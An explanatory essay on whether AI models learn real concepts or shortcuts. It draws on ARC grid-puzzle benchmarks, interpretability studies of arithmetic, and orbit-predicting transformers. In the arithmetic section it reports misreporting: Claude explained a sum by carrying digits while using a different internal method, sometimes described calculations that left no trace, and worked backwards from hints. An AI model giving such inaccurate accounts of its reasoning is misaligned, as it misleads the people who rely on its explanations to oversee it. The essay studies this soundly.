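The models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. With Python, Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5% of the items but solved only 5.8%, Claude stated it for 14.4% but solved only 6.9%, and o3 stated it for 40.0%. In text, o3 almost always produced the correct grid when it had the intended rule, but it did so only about half the time with pictures. The models misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or confused one colour with another. Scoring only the output grids would therefore underestimate how often the models understood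 the task.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, also blame vision for most failures on puzzles of this type. They had a model describe each picture separately in words before it looked for a rule, so that the descriptions could not reveal a pattern across the pictures. The same models then did significantly better. Based on the models' written reasoning, they attributed about 80% of failures to misperception. The true share may be lower, because they assigned each failure to the first step that went wrong. Perception comes first, so a failure counted as misperception even if the model would also have reasoned badly.

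Wang and colleagues add that a puzzle becomes far harder for people when it is printed as rows of numbers. Each format therefore puts either people or models at a disadvantage, so neither allows a fair comparison of their reasoning.

When o3 was given the puzzles as pictures, about 30% of its correct outputs still came with an unintended or incorrect rule, much the same as with text. The number codes in the text prompt therefore can't be the only cause of the shortcuts, although o3 may have used Python to turn the pictures back into numbers.

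### A model that knew the colours

While checking the scores of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize (2025), which runs competitions on these puzzles, found this in the model's reasoning: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." The prompt contained only numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but ARC uses 3 for green and 6 for magenta. The model is unlikely to have learned this colour code elsewhere. The standard numbering for text colours in computer terminals, for instance, makes 3 yellow and 6 cyan. ARC Prize concludes that the model's training data included a good deal of ARC material.

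Chollet released many of the tasks so that developers could train on them, and official scores come from other tasks that remain private, so this isn't contamination in the usual sense. Chollet and colleagues argue that a private set protects a test less when its tasks closely resemble the public ones and a model has trained on many of those, a weakness it shares with a random held-out sample. They can't tell whether developers caused this deliberately or how much it raises scores.

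The colour names show that the model was trained on the format, but they don't show that it solved the tasks by a shortcut. A model that translates 3 into "green" is closer to seeing the grid as a person does, and it may be less likely to sort shapes by number.

Beger and colleagues tested for dependence on the format more directly by replacing the digits with symbols, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1, which leaves every intended rule unchanged. Averaged over two runs, GPT-5.2's score fell from 79% to 65% on the original ARC tasks and from 23% to 15% on the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2. Beger and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and suggest that the model had overfitted to the digits, meaning that it had learned patterns specific to them. Rows of punctuation may also be harder for language models to process. Changing which digit stands for which colour would help to separate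 the two explanations, because the grids would be as readable as before.

### Sixteen hundred new tasks

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program to generate new tasks instead of using published ones. The program combines a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action. For example, it can draw a rectangle with small markers in and around it, select the markers inside and turn them green. If it selects the markers above some object instead, the concept changes from "inside and outside" to "above and below", while the action stays the same.

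They used the program to make ConceptARC-100, which has 100 tasks for each of the 16 concepts, with three examples and ten test grids per task. They checked all 1,600 tasks by hand. A reviewer who didn't know the intended concepts named the right concept for 96.75% of the tasks.

The researchers tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, so the results are not direct evidence about the leading commercial ones. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, averaged 63.5% on the new tasks, compared with 86.7% on the original ConceptARC. Mondorf and colleagues judge the new tasks to be no harder and suspect that some models had trained on the old ones. That seems to be only part of the explanation, because leaked answers should have helped more evenly across concepts. Qwen's score fell from 98% to 83% on "center" but from 91% to 33% on "count". In the original counting tasks, the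 solver usually draws the count as a separate bar, but in the new ones the count appears as stripes on top of the input grid, which may well be harder.

Qwen solved all ten test grids on only 23.2% of the tasks, but it solved at least one grid on 93%. Careless copying could explain the first figure but not both. A model that found the right rule for 70% of the tasks and then spoiled one grid in ten would average 63% and solve all ten grids on about 24% of the tasks, but it would solve at least one grid on only 70%. On many tasks, Qwen must therefore have solved some grids and failed others for reasons other than slips. It may have used a rule that covers only some of the cases. It also answered each test grid separately, so it may have found the intended rule one time and missed it the next, as the models did in the repeated runs on the original items.

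The more examples a task has, the fewer rules fit them all. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small vision model, VARC, from scratch on the new tasks. With three examples per task, it solved all ten test grids on 2% of the tasks. With 24, it did so on 58.3%. This was well above the result for any of the language models, but they had only three examples per task.

### Grouping tasks by what to do

Mondorf and colleagues also recorded Qwen's internal state just after it had read the third example of a task, and measured how close the states for different tasks were to each other. They then calculated how often a task's state was closer to that of a task with the same label than to that of a task with a different label. A score of 50% means the label makes no difference.

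| Label | How often tasks with the same label were closer |
|---|---|
| Action (recolour, move, remove and so on) | 73.4% |
| Designers' concept | 64.5% |
| Layout | 62.5% |
| Way of selecting objects | 57.7% |

These figures come from the layer of the network where grouping by action was strongest. In the early layers, layout mattered most. Tasks with the same action may also look alike, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only tasks with similar layout, size and colouring. The figure for action fell only slightly, to 71.6%.

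This is reasonable evidence of abstraction. Two tasks that both move objects can differ in their shapes, colours and layout, and neither the input grid nor the output grid shows the movement on its own. A model that had learned only a separate trick for each task would not be expected to group them together. But the designers mostly meant to test other concepts, such as whether an object is inside or outside. That usually determines which objects a rule applies to, and the way of selecting objects left the weakest trace of the four.

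The researchers describe this evidence as correlational. They didn't alter the internal states to see whether Qwen's answers would change, as Prakash and colleagues did with false-belief stories. They also recorded the states before the model began writing out its reasoning, so a concept it worked out later wouldn't appear in them. A person asked to sort the same 1,600 tasks into piles might also put the recolouring tasks together, whatever the designers had called them.

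## One grid rule tested in five ways

The ConceptARC researchers had to read each of the models' rules and judge by hand whether it was the intended one. Three of them, Claas Beger, Ryan Yi and Melanie Mitchell, later avoided this step in *PotARCin* by asking for the rule as a computer program, which another program can check. They used the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, the original set of grid puzzles, and 50 new puzzles of their own, called P-ARC. Besides asking for the usual output grid, they asked five more questions about the same rule, four of them adapted from the potemkin experiments of Mancoridis and colleagues.

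### A program that makes examples and a program that checks them

A person normally has to mark the answer to a request like "make up another example". The benchmark instead uses two programs for each puzzle. A generator produces new pairs of input and output grids, and a verifier works out the correct output for any input grid. When a model proposes a pair, a computer can run the verifier on the input grid and compare the result with the model's output grid.

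*ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) provides generators for all 400 public puzzles. In one puzzle, the input shows three pink rectangles, some with holes, and the output adds a green border around each rectangle and fills the holes with yellow. The generator picks positions and sizes at random, starts again if rectangles overlap, and draws the input and output from the same list of rectangles. Generating examples this way is easier than solving the puzzle, because the generator never has to find a rectangle in a picture.

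Moffitt also used the generators to run a Google contest for the shortest programs that solve the puzzles. If programs had been checked only against the published examples, contestants could have submitted ones that stored the answers. The generators made that impractical by producing hundreds of new examples per puzzle.

Some of the verifiers are winning entries from this contest, and others come from RE-ARC, an older collection described in *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (2024). Beger, Yi and Mitchell accepted a verifier only if it gave the right output for the original examples as well as about 250 stored ones and 50 fresh ones. They found at least one for 394 puzzles and wrote verifiers for the other six themselves.

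### One puzzle and the questions about it

In one of the simplest puzzles, the input is a three-by-three grid with one grey cell in each row. The position of the grey cell determines the colour of the whole row in the output. Say that left means red, middle means yellow and right means green. The table shows the tasks that test a model on this rule after it has seen the examples.

| Question | What the model receives | A correct answer |
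|---|---|---|
| Standard | An input with grey cells at left, right, middle | Rows of red, green, yellow |
| Definition | A request for a program | A program that finds the grey cell in each row and colours the row to match |
| Classification | Five pairs of grids | The right verdict, valid or invalid, on all five |
| Generation | A request for a new pair | For instance, grey at left, left, right, with rows of red, red, green |
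| Editing | A spoiled pair, with grey in the middle of every row and output rows of yellow, blue, yellow | The same pair with the blue row turned yellow |
| Inversion | An output with rows of green, red, red | An input with grey cells at right, left, left |

The model answers each question in a new conversation, so it never sees its other answers.

The questions differ in strictness. A program must work on hundreds of grids, while an inversion has to be right only once. In editing, the model may change up to 70% of the cells in each grid, so on a three-by-three grid it could replace six of the nine cells, or two whole rows. In generation and inversion, models often gave the simplest valid example they could. The scores are therefore a poor guide to which use of a rule is hardest.

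The new examples also have to resemble the published ones. In RE-ARC's version of the grey-cell puzzle, the grids are wider and each row is coloured according to which of its three regions contains the odd cell. That rule fits the three-by-three examples too, but nobody could infer it from them. Only about 3% of the models' programs passed on RE-ARC's broader examples. For the main results, the researchers used Moffitt's generators because these stay close to the originals.

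### Five ways to spoil an example

Classification and editing need wrong examples that look plausible. The researchers made them in five ways and used the verifier to confirm that each one broke the rule. The table gives the lowest and highest rates at which the five models accepted these examples as valid.

| How the pair goes wrong | Accepted, 400 public puzzles | Accepted, 50 new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
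| The output is a wrong answer made by a person | 8–31% | 47–71% |
| A verifier with part of its code removed produced the output | 2–27% | 0–23% |
| One patch has changed colour | 3–40% | 0–50% |
| The pair comes from a different puzzle with a similar rule | 2–40% | 0–31% |
| The output belongs to another input of the same puzzle | 2–18% | 3–24% |

The human errors for the public puzzles come from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), which collected attempts at ARC tasks from 1,729 people. For the new puzzles, the team used its own members' failed attempts and added errors that the puzzle writers designed. Human errors were the hardest kind for the three commercial models on the public puzzles and for all five models on the new ones.

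Beger, Yi and Mitchell explain that such errors often come from a related but wrong reading of the rule, or from a slip that is easy to miss. The first kind would be useful in a keystone, but a model that accepts a person's wrong answer may have overlooked one misplaced cell rather than misread the rule in the same way.

### Five models and a changed ranking

The researchers ran each model twice on all 400 public puzzles. The last column of the table is the product of the five separate scores, which the next part explains. All figures are percentages.

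| Model | Standard | Definition | Classification | Generation | Editing | Inversion | All five | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 88.0 | 85.8 | 88.2 | 58.2 | 40.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 66.8 | 71.5 | 78.9 | 88.2 | 91.0 | 37.6 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 83.8 | 77.2 | 84.0 | 85.1 | 46.6 | 34.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 56.6 | 42.4 | 64.6 | 68.6 | 76.6 | 20.6 | 8.1 |
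| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 64.5 | 63.5 | 71.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 | 38.6 | 20.1 |

Gemini and Claude score almost the same on the standard question, but Gemini's share of puzzles with all five other questions passed is 20.6 percentage points higher. Kimi scores lowest on the standard question but passes all five others on roughly the same share of puzzles as Claude.

Kimi's results suggest that the standard question can also underrate a model. Its programs were right slightly more often than its answers to the standard question, even though each program had to work on hundreds of grids. Kimi may often have found the rule but made a mistake when writing out the grid, a mistake that a computer running its program would not make.

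### How much of the drop is arithmetic

Passing five questions is harder than passing one, even for a model with no inconsistency at all. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing each question, and its result on one question is unrelated to its results on the others. Its chance of passing all five is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

The researchers call this product the independence baseline. The true figure could be as high as 80%, if the model failed every question on the same fifth of the puzzles, or as low as zero, if it failed exactly one question on each puzzle.

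For GPT-5.4 the product is 0.736 × 0.838 × 0.772 × 0.840 × 0.851, or about 34%, but it passed all five on 46.6% of puzzles. Every model scored 7 to 19 points above its product, as expected, because some puzzles are easy in every form and others hard. A large drop from the standard score is therefore not by itself evidence of inconsistency, since independent errors would have produced a larger drop.

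To pass all five tests on a puzzle, a model must give eight correct answers, five of them in the classification test, and write a correct program. If it had a 95% chance of getting each of these nine right, independently of the others, it would pass 63% of the puzzles, a little more than Gemini did.

Chance also affects which puzzles a model passes. GPT-5.4 passed 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in the other, but only 146 in both.

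To test whether varied questions expose more failures than repeated ones, the researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five kinds of question and asked it each question ten more times. Asking one question of each kind exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for asking a typical single kind five times. The difference is statistically significant, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10.5 percentage points.

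The mixed set's advantage also depends almost entirely on generation, the exception to the pattern. Without generation, the figures are 15.0% and 14.4%. The mixed set seems to have done better mainly because it always included the kind of question on which GPT-5.4 was least reliable. The researchers call the result their central practical argument for testing several uses of a rule, but 20 puzzles and one model are weak support for it.

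Another experiment drew ten new sets of examples for each of 20 such puzzles. GPT-5.4 had passed all 20 before, but it now failed at least one set on 15 of them. Its programs never failed, even on up to 10,000 additional grids. On average it passed 92% of the classification questions, 83.5% of generation, 94.5% of editing and 91% of inversion. If failures on these four tests were independent, it would pass everything on about 66% of sets, which is close to the actual 70%. So on puzzles that GPT-5.4 could already solve, most of the failures look like unrelated slips.

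### When a model contradicts its own program

Since the model's definition is a program, the researchers could run it on the grids in the model's other answers. They considered cases where the program gave the right output for all of a puzzle's published examples, including the test grid. The program's output matched the model's other answer 99.1% of the time when that answer was right, but only 21.1% of the time when it was wrong. If the model had been consistently applying a mistaken rule, its program would have matched its wrong answers too, so a mistaken rule can't explain most of the errors.

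A program that follows the true rule can hardly ever agree with a wrong answer, so selecting correct programs nearly guarantees low agreement. The 21.1% therefore doesn't measure how often models are consistent. A more informative figure is how often a model with a correct program gives a wrong answer, which can be calculated for the public puzzles from the counts in *PotARCin*.

| Other question | Wrong, despite a correct program | Share of those errors that fit the program |
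|---|---|---|
| Classification (each pair) | 7% | 5% |
| Generation | 16% | 37% |
| Inversion | 10% | 52% |

Overall, about 9% of these answers were wrong, and about 7% were wrong and contradicted the model's program. GPT-5.4 contradicted a correct program on about 2% of the pairs it classified, while MiniMax did so on about 16%. The researchers describe such contradictions as frequent, but for the better models they are a small minority of answers.

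Some of the errors that fit the model's program may not be mistakes by the model. The examples in the puzzle above never show a row with two grey cells, so one sound program might use the first grey cell and another the last. If a model proposed such a row, the verifier could mark it wrong even though the model's program accepted it. In generation, the benchmark also rejects copies of the published examples, which a correct program would accept.

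A working program is a much better keystone than a textbook definition, but a model could still have memorised the program. The public puzzles and programs that solve them are online, and at least one of the five models, Claude Opus 4.6, reportedly trained on the puzzles.

### Fifty new puzzles

P-ARC was meant to remove that advantage. Its puzzles involve tasks such as tracing bouncing objects, solving small sudokus and finding the shortest network connecting several points. On the standard question, the models scored between 17% (Kimi) and 64% (Claude), but they passed all five other questions in only 1% to 8% of attempts. Claude's 8% represents eight passes in 100 attempts, with two attempts per puzzle, so these scores can't reliably rank the models.

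A model can't pass all five questions without a correct program, so low program scores limit how often it can pass all five. Claude solved 64% of the test grids, but only 25% of its programs were correct. The researchers attribute about 85% of failed programs on P-ARC to the wrong rule, because these programs ran and returned a wrong grid. A program with the right rule and a bug would also return a wrong grid, so the true share is probably lower. Completing one small sudoku is also easier than writing a program that completes any small sudoku.

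Classification scores need a different baseline because about 71% of the pairs are invalid. A model that always answered "invalid" would get all five pairs right on 19.1% of the public puzzles and 16.0% of the new ones. On the new puzzles, Gemini scored 19% and MiniMax 14%, both close to that baseline. Yet Gemini accepted 77% of the valid pairs and rejected more than 85% of every kind of spoiled pair except the human errors. It could evidently tell many valid pairs from invalid ones, though it seldom classified all five in a puzzle correctly.

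The models generally ran at low reasoning effort to limit the cost, which probably affected their scores a good deal. When the researchers turned off Claude's reasoning, its score for all five questions on the public puzzles fell from 37.6% to 21.8%. They didn't test higher effort. On P-ARC, Claude used about twice as many tokens as Gemini or GPT-5.4, even at the low setting, so its lead there may partly reflect more computation.

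The benchmark can also be wrong, because a pair that the verifier rejects may follow another rule that fits the examples. Mondorf and colleagues found that at least one model solved all ten test grids on 69% of their generated puzzles, so faulty puzzles can't be the main reason that the best single model solved all ten on far fewer. *PotARCin* gives no comparable figure for its five questions.

### What a comparison with people would need

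Nobody has given people the five questions. The team showed each candidate P-ARC puzzle to at least one member who hadn't written it, usually two or three, and kept it if anyone found the right output, with several attempts allowed. This shows that the puzzles are solvable, but not how often ordinary people would solve them.

People would probably do badly if they had to get all five questions right. On the standard question for the same 400 public puzzles, the participants in *H-ARC* averaged 59.9% on their first attempt and 76.2% within three. The first figure is below all five models' scores. If people had an independent 60% chance of getting each question right, they would pass all five only 8% of the time. Their real score would be higher, because puzzles also vary in difficulty for people, but it could well be below Gemini's 58%.

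A fairer comparison would start with people who have already stated the rule correctly. Few could write a program, but they could explain the rule in words for someone else to follow. Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues (2021) ran this kind of experiment in *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*. For 88% of the 400 puzzles, another person could produce the right output from at least one written description, without seeing the examples. The writers also had to produce the output themselves, and on average only about 75% got it right. Some of the other 25% had presumably misunderstood the rule, but others may have understood it and drawn the grid wrongly, so this result can't be compared directly with the models' 9%.

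To support the potemkin account, people whose description worked would have to make far fewer errors on the other questions than models whose program worked. The people would also have to be given the same number of attempts as the models, and no feedback. If people also misjudged 7% of the pairs, the models' contradictions would look like ordinary carelessness.

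## Sums and planetary orbits predicted without the textbook method

Most of the evidence so far comes from models' answers. For short sums, researchers can also find the parts inside a model that produce the result. They can then compare its method with the one taught in school, which is to line up the digits, add each column from the right and carry the one.

### Hundreds of partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how four open models, mainly Llama3-8B, completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The numbers went up to 300, and the models had to answer without writing any steps. Llama3-8B receives each whole number up to about 1,000 as a single token, or unit of text, so it has no separate digits to line up.

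To find which components mattered, the researchers ran a model on one problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and stored each component's activity. They then ran it on "226 − 68 =", replacing one component's activity with the stored version. If this made 158 less likely or 38 more likely, that component mattered. A few components copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the end of the prompt, where neurons in later layers produce the answer. (A neuron computes a single number from the output of earlier layers.) About 200 neurons in each of these later layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic.

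Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when a number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, when the result has a 6 in the tens place, or when the two numbers are equal. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule of this kind, though they counted a neuron as a match even if it followed the rule in only about 60% of cases.

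The table applies four such rules to 226 − 68, with one vote each. The first rule belongs to the real neuron, and the others are invented examples of types that the researchers found. The third rule works because 226 and 68 leave remainders of 1 and 3 when divided by 5, so their difference must leave a remainder of 3.

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Even | Remainder 3 on division by 5 | 5 in the tens place | Votes |
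|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| 168 | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| 153 | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 |
| 258 | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 157 | yes | no | no | yes | 2 |

Only 158 fits all four rules, although no single rule picks it out. Without the first rule, it would tie with 58, 258 and every other number ending in 58. A real model has many more rules, which overlap and carry different weights, so it depends less on any one of them.

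The researchers tested this account by switching neurons off. When they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems it covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and accuracy on other problems fell less. They also tested each problem by switching off neurons whose rules applied to it. In Pythia-6.9B, another of the four models, switching off 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less. This is strong evidence that the model uses the rules, just as Prakash and colleagues' interventions were strong evidence for belief tracking.

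More rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, contrary to the researchers' suspicion that it fails when too few rules apply. But the rules gave the right answer slightly less total support on the problems it got wrong.

### Adding by turning dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models and a close relative of a third, and concluded that they do have an algorithm for addition. They propose that a model represents each number by its position on a line and on four circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and adds two numbers by combining their angles on the circles. On a circle with period T, the number a sits at an angle of 360° × a/T.

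To add 36 and 59 on the ten-unit dial, start with their positions, 216° and 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. On the hundred-unit dial, 129.6° and 212.4° add up to 342°, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on that dial, so a small error could change the answer, but the position on the ten-unit dial shows that the last digit is 5.

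To test whether the models use this representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a number's internal state with a reconstruction from the line and the four dials. For addition, the reconstruction supported the right answer about 86% as strongly as the original state. For multiplication by 1.5, the figure was 66%, so the dials probably don't capture everything the models represent about numbers.

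The two accounts are more compatible than they appear from their titles. A neuron that responds to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 could be getting that information from the five-unit dial. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models have such periodic features but think these features are only part of the mechanism.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses one addition mechanism for hours, days and months. To work out which month comes five months after October, for example, it would add 10 and 5 to get 15, then convert this to 3, for March. This mechanism is more general than a separate trick for each type of question, but the study covers only one model.

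### The method Claude used and the method it described

Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. Their technique, from *Circuit Tracing* by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, replaces the model's neurons with a larger set of units called features, which are easier to interpret, and follows how the features influence one another.

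*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes two parallel paths that a model uses to add 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives something near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and a memorised table gives 5 as the last digit of any sum of numbers ending in 6 and 9. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate replaces the carry and only has to be within five of the correct answer, so an estimate of 89 would have led to 85.

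The researchers then asked Claude how it had got its answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the one and added the tens. When they traced the sum again in this longer conversation, they found the same two paths as before. They explain that a model learns to describe arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to do arithmetic through a different process.

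This is a problem for any test that accepts a model's explanation as evidence of how it reached its answer. In the ConceptARC experiments, Beger and colleagues checked whether each model's stated rule described the grid it had produced. Claude's explanation would pass the same check, because carrying the one also gives 95. Wrong answers would be more informative, because forgetting to carry gives 85, while an estimate that is too high by more than five leads to 105.

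The explanation is still evidence that Claude has learned the school method, and it might well use that method if asked to write out its working. Written steps can affect the answer, because the model reads them before it continues. But they aren't always genuine. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that when Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation that left no trace inside the model. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from it.

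Claude also uses the two-path method in text that doesn't look like a sum. The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 is active when Claude predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count from 1959. Claude correctly predicts 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. They caution that their analysis method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose successful cases to present.

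### Longer sums and newer models

Outsiders can't inspect the leading commercial models in this way, but they can study the models' mistakes. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, gave several models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 10,000 additions of numbers with up to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Every model became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, except a version of Gemini that could run code.

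Two types of mistake account for 88% of Claude's errors, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini's. The first is misalignment, where the model adds as if one number had shifted sideways by one or more digits. GPT-5 receives long numbers in groups of three digits, and it was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three. The second is a wrong carry in a borderline column, one that adds up to 9 or 10. The models made carry errors much less often in columns with sums like 17, where a child who forgets to carry could just as easily go wrong.

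If the carry depends on an approximate quantity inside the model, one would expect borderline errors. *Close enough?* (2026) cites work by Wen and colleagues in which noise pushes an internal carry signal over the boundary between two digits. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that a model's internal states during addition cluster by digit and, within each digit, by the carry coming in from the right. So at least some models represent a carry, even if they don't calculate it the way a child does.

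Bie and colleagues also found that borderline errors are largely independent, so the chances of getting each column right multiply, as in the independence baseline for the grid questions. A model that gets 2% of borderline columns wrong will get 82% of sums with 10 such columns right, and 67% of sums with 20. The accuracy of a careless person who knew the correct procedure would fall in a similar way, so falling accuracy on long sums doesn't show that a model lacks a general method. The misalignments are better evidence that a model uses an unusual method, because they depend on how the software splits up the digits.

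### A model that predicts planets

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained why, with a law that gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance r between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict where a planet will be, but Newton's law also applies to many other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

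The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It was not a chatbot, and its training data included no physics books. Its predictions for new solar systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions account for all the variation in the data. For predictions one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast in which the planet stays where it is.

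To find out what the model had learned beyond orbits, the researchers developed an "inductive bias probe". A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise from a few examples in one way rather than another. Suppose someone starts on the first of five squares in a line. The instructions "right, right" and "right, stay, right" both lead to the third square. A learner who keeps track of the square and sees the first sequence labelled "blue" should expect the second to be blue too.

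1. The researchers specify what matters according to Newton, which is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They call this the state.
2. They make up 100 small tasks with 100 examples each. In every task the answer is a simple function of the state, but the function differs from task to task.
3. They train a separate copy of the orbit model on each task.
4. All 100 copies make predictions for the same new inputs.
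5. For many pairs of inputs, the researchers measure how similar the predictions are, and compare this with the predictions of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state.

If the copies generalised from the state, they would make similar predictions for inputs that the oracle treats alike. Instead, they often made similar predictions for very different states, and their predictions often differed when the states were similar.

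A transformer trained on walks along five squares always predicted a legal next move, but on the probe it scored only 0.48 for giving the same label to sequences that end on the same square and 0.68 for distinguishing sequences that end on different ones. On both scales, 0 means no useful information and 1 is perfect. An older type of network, the LSTM, scored 0.78 and 0.92, so a network trained only to predict the next step doesn't have to score poorly.

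In the board game Othello, the networks tended to confuse different boards when the same moves were legal on both. Predicting a legal move doesn't require knowing the whole board, and the networks apparently learned little more about it than they needed.

### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues also trained the orbit model to predict gravitational force directly. They gave it 1% of the true forces for the planets of our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for a formula that fit its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of systems. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, and three didn't include distance. When they ran the same search on an oracle's predictions, it found Newton's law all five times.

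The paper concludes that the model behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That goes further than the evidence, because the five samples were drawn at random from the predictions of a single adapted model. If those predictions follow no short formula, the search will return a different bad fit for each sample. It is safer to conclude that the model had no simple law of force.

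A planet's path reveals almost nothing about its own mass, because a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is harder to move. The test may therefore also seem unfair. The researchers partly allowed for this by including two true force values from each test system in the training data. In the solar-system experiment, they scaled the forces so that the planet's mass made no difference. A model they trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, did no better.

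A small experiment with chatbots gave similar results. OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received 450 positions of a planet and 10 force values, and had to fill in the missing values without being told that they were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although all three models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked.

### Kepler's method or Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues set up the task. The original setup divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model had no information at the start of training about which bins were adjacent. It learned only an imprecise map of space, and a model can't calculate a force that depends on distance without accurate distances. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary coordinates and added noise during training to keep small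 errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the model received as input, and measured how well a linear formula could recover various quantities from its internal states.

| Past positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With a long history, the model seems to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did. With only two positions, its states represent the force almost perfectly. Liu and colleagues describe the second model as having discovered Newton's mechanics, but the set-up does much of the work. Over a short interval Δt, the next position is approximately

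next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (Δt)²

All the simulated planets orbited the same sun, so the acceleration depended only on position. A model that accurately predicts the next position from the last two must therefore calculate something very close to the acceleration, or force per unit of mass. The measurements are also only correlational, like the grouping of grid tasks in Qwen's internal states.

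The model with the longer history predicted orbits more accurately. A single planet follows an ellipse around its sun, so fitting an ellipse isn't a shortcut in that case. The fit would fail if a third heavy body disturbed the orbit, but Newton's law would still apply.

### When partial rules amount to a method

People don't always use textbook methods either. Many would add 36 and 59 by adding 60 to 36 and taking away 1, and a child can catch a ball without knowing any mechanics. But a good catch is weak evidence that the child can calculate the force on the ball, and the orbit model's accurate predictions are equally weak evidence that it can calculate the force on a planet.

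Partial rules can also combine to give an exact answer. Each whole number from 0 to 1,000 has a unique combination of remainders when divided by 7, 11 and 13, because these three multiply to 1,001. To calculate 226 − 68, start with the remainders of each number, which are 2, 6 and 5 for 226 and 5, 2 and 3 for 68. Subtracting the second set from the first gives −3, 4 and 2, and adding 7 to the −3 makes it 4. The only number in the range with remainders 4, 4 and 2 is 158. This is a complete algorithm that uses no columns or carrying, and the remainder rules that Nikankin and colleagues list include all three divisors.

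Millière and Rathkopf judge the rules by how generally they work. Within the range the researchers tested, Llama3-8B got 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications right, so its rules come close to a working algorithm for small additions. But a rule about results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with seven-digit numbers, whereas carrying works for numbers of any length because it repeats one small step.

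Small networks can learn general procedures of this kind. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a transformer trained to add numbers of several digits, whose inner workings the researchers fully verified. They then built it into a larger network and trained that network to both add and subtract, and it reused much of the addition machinery. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a small transformer learned to look up the values of variables and add them, using periodic features much like the dials.

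These networks were trained on little besides arithmetic, so they show what a transformer can learn, which may differ from what it learns from ordinary text. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of its training and found that the partial rules had built up gradually. The rules already accounted for most of the correct answers in the earliest version that could do arithmetic well.

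## What a passed test supports about a model

Hospital staff who read about a model's high score on a medical exam want to know how the model will do with patients. Inferring this from the score takes several steps.

1. The model scored well on the test.
2. A system that lacks the concept would be unlikely to score well on this test.
3. So the model probably has the concept.
4. A system that has the concept usually applies it correctly where it is needed.
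5. So the model will probably do well where the concept is needed.

Shortcuts and contamination both undermine premise 2. Premise 4 can fail separately. For example, models that had written a correct program for a grid rule still got about 9% of other questions about the same rule wrong.

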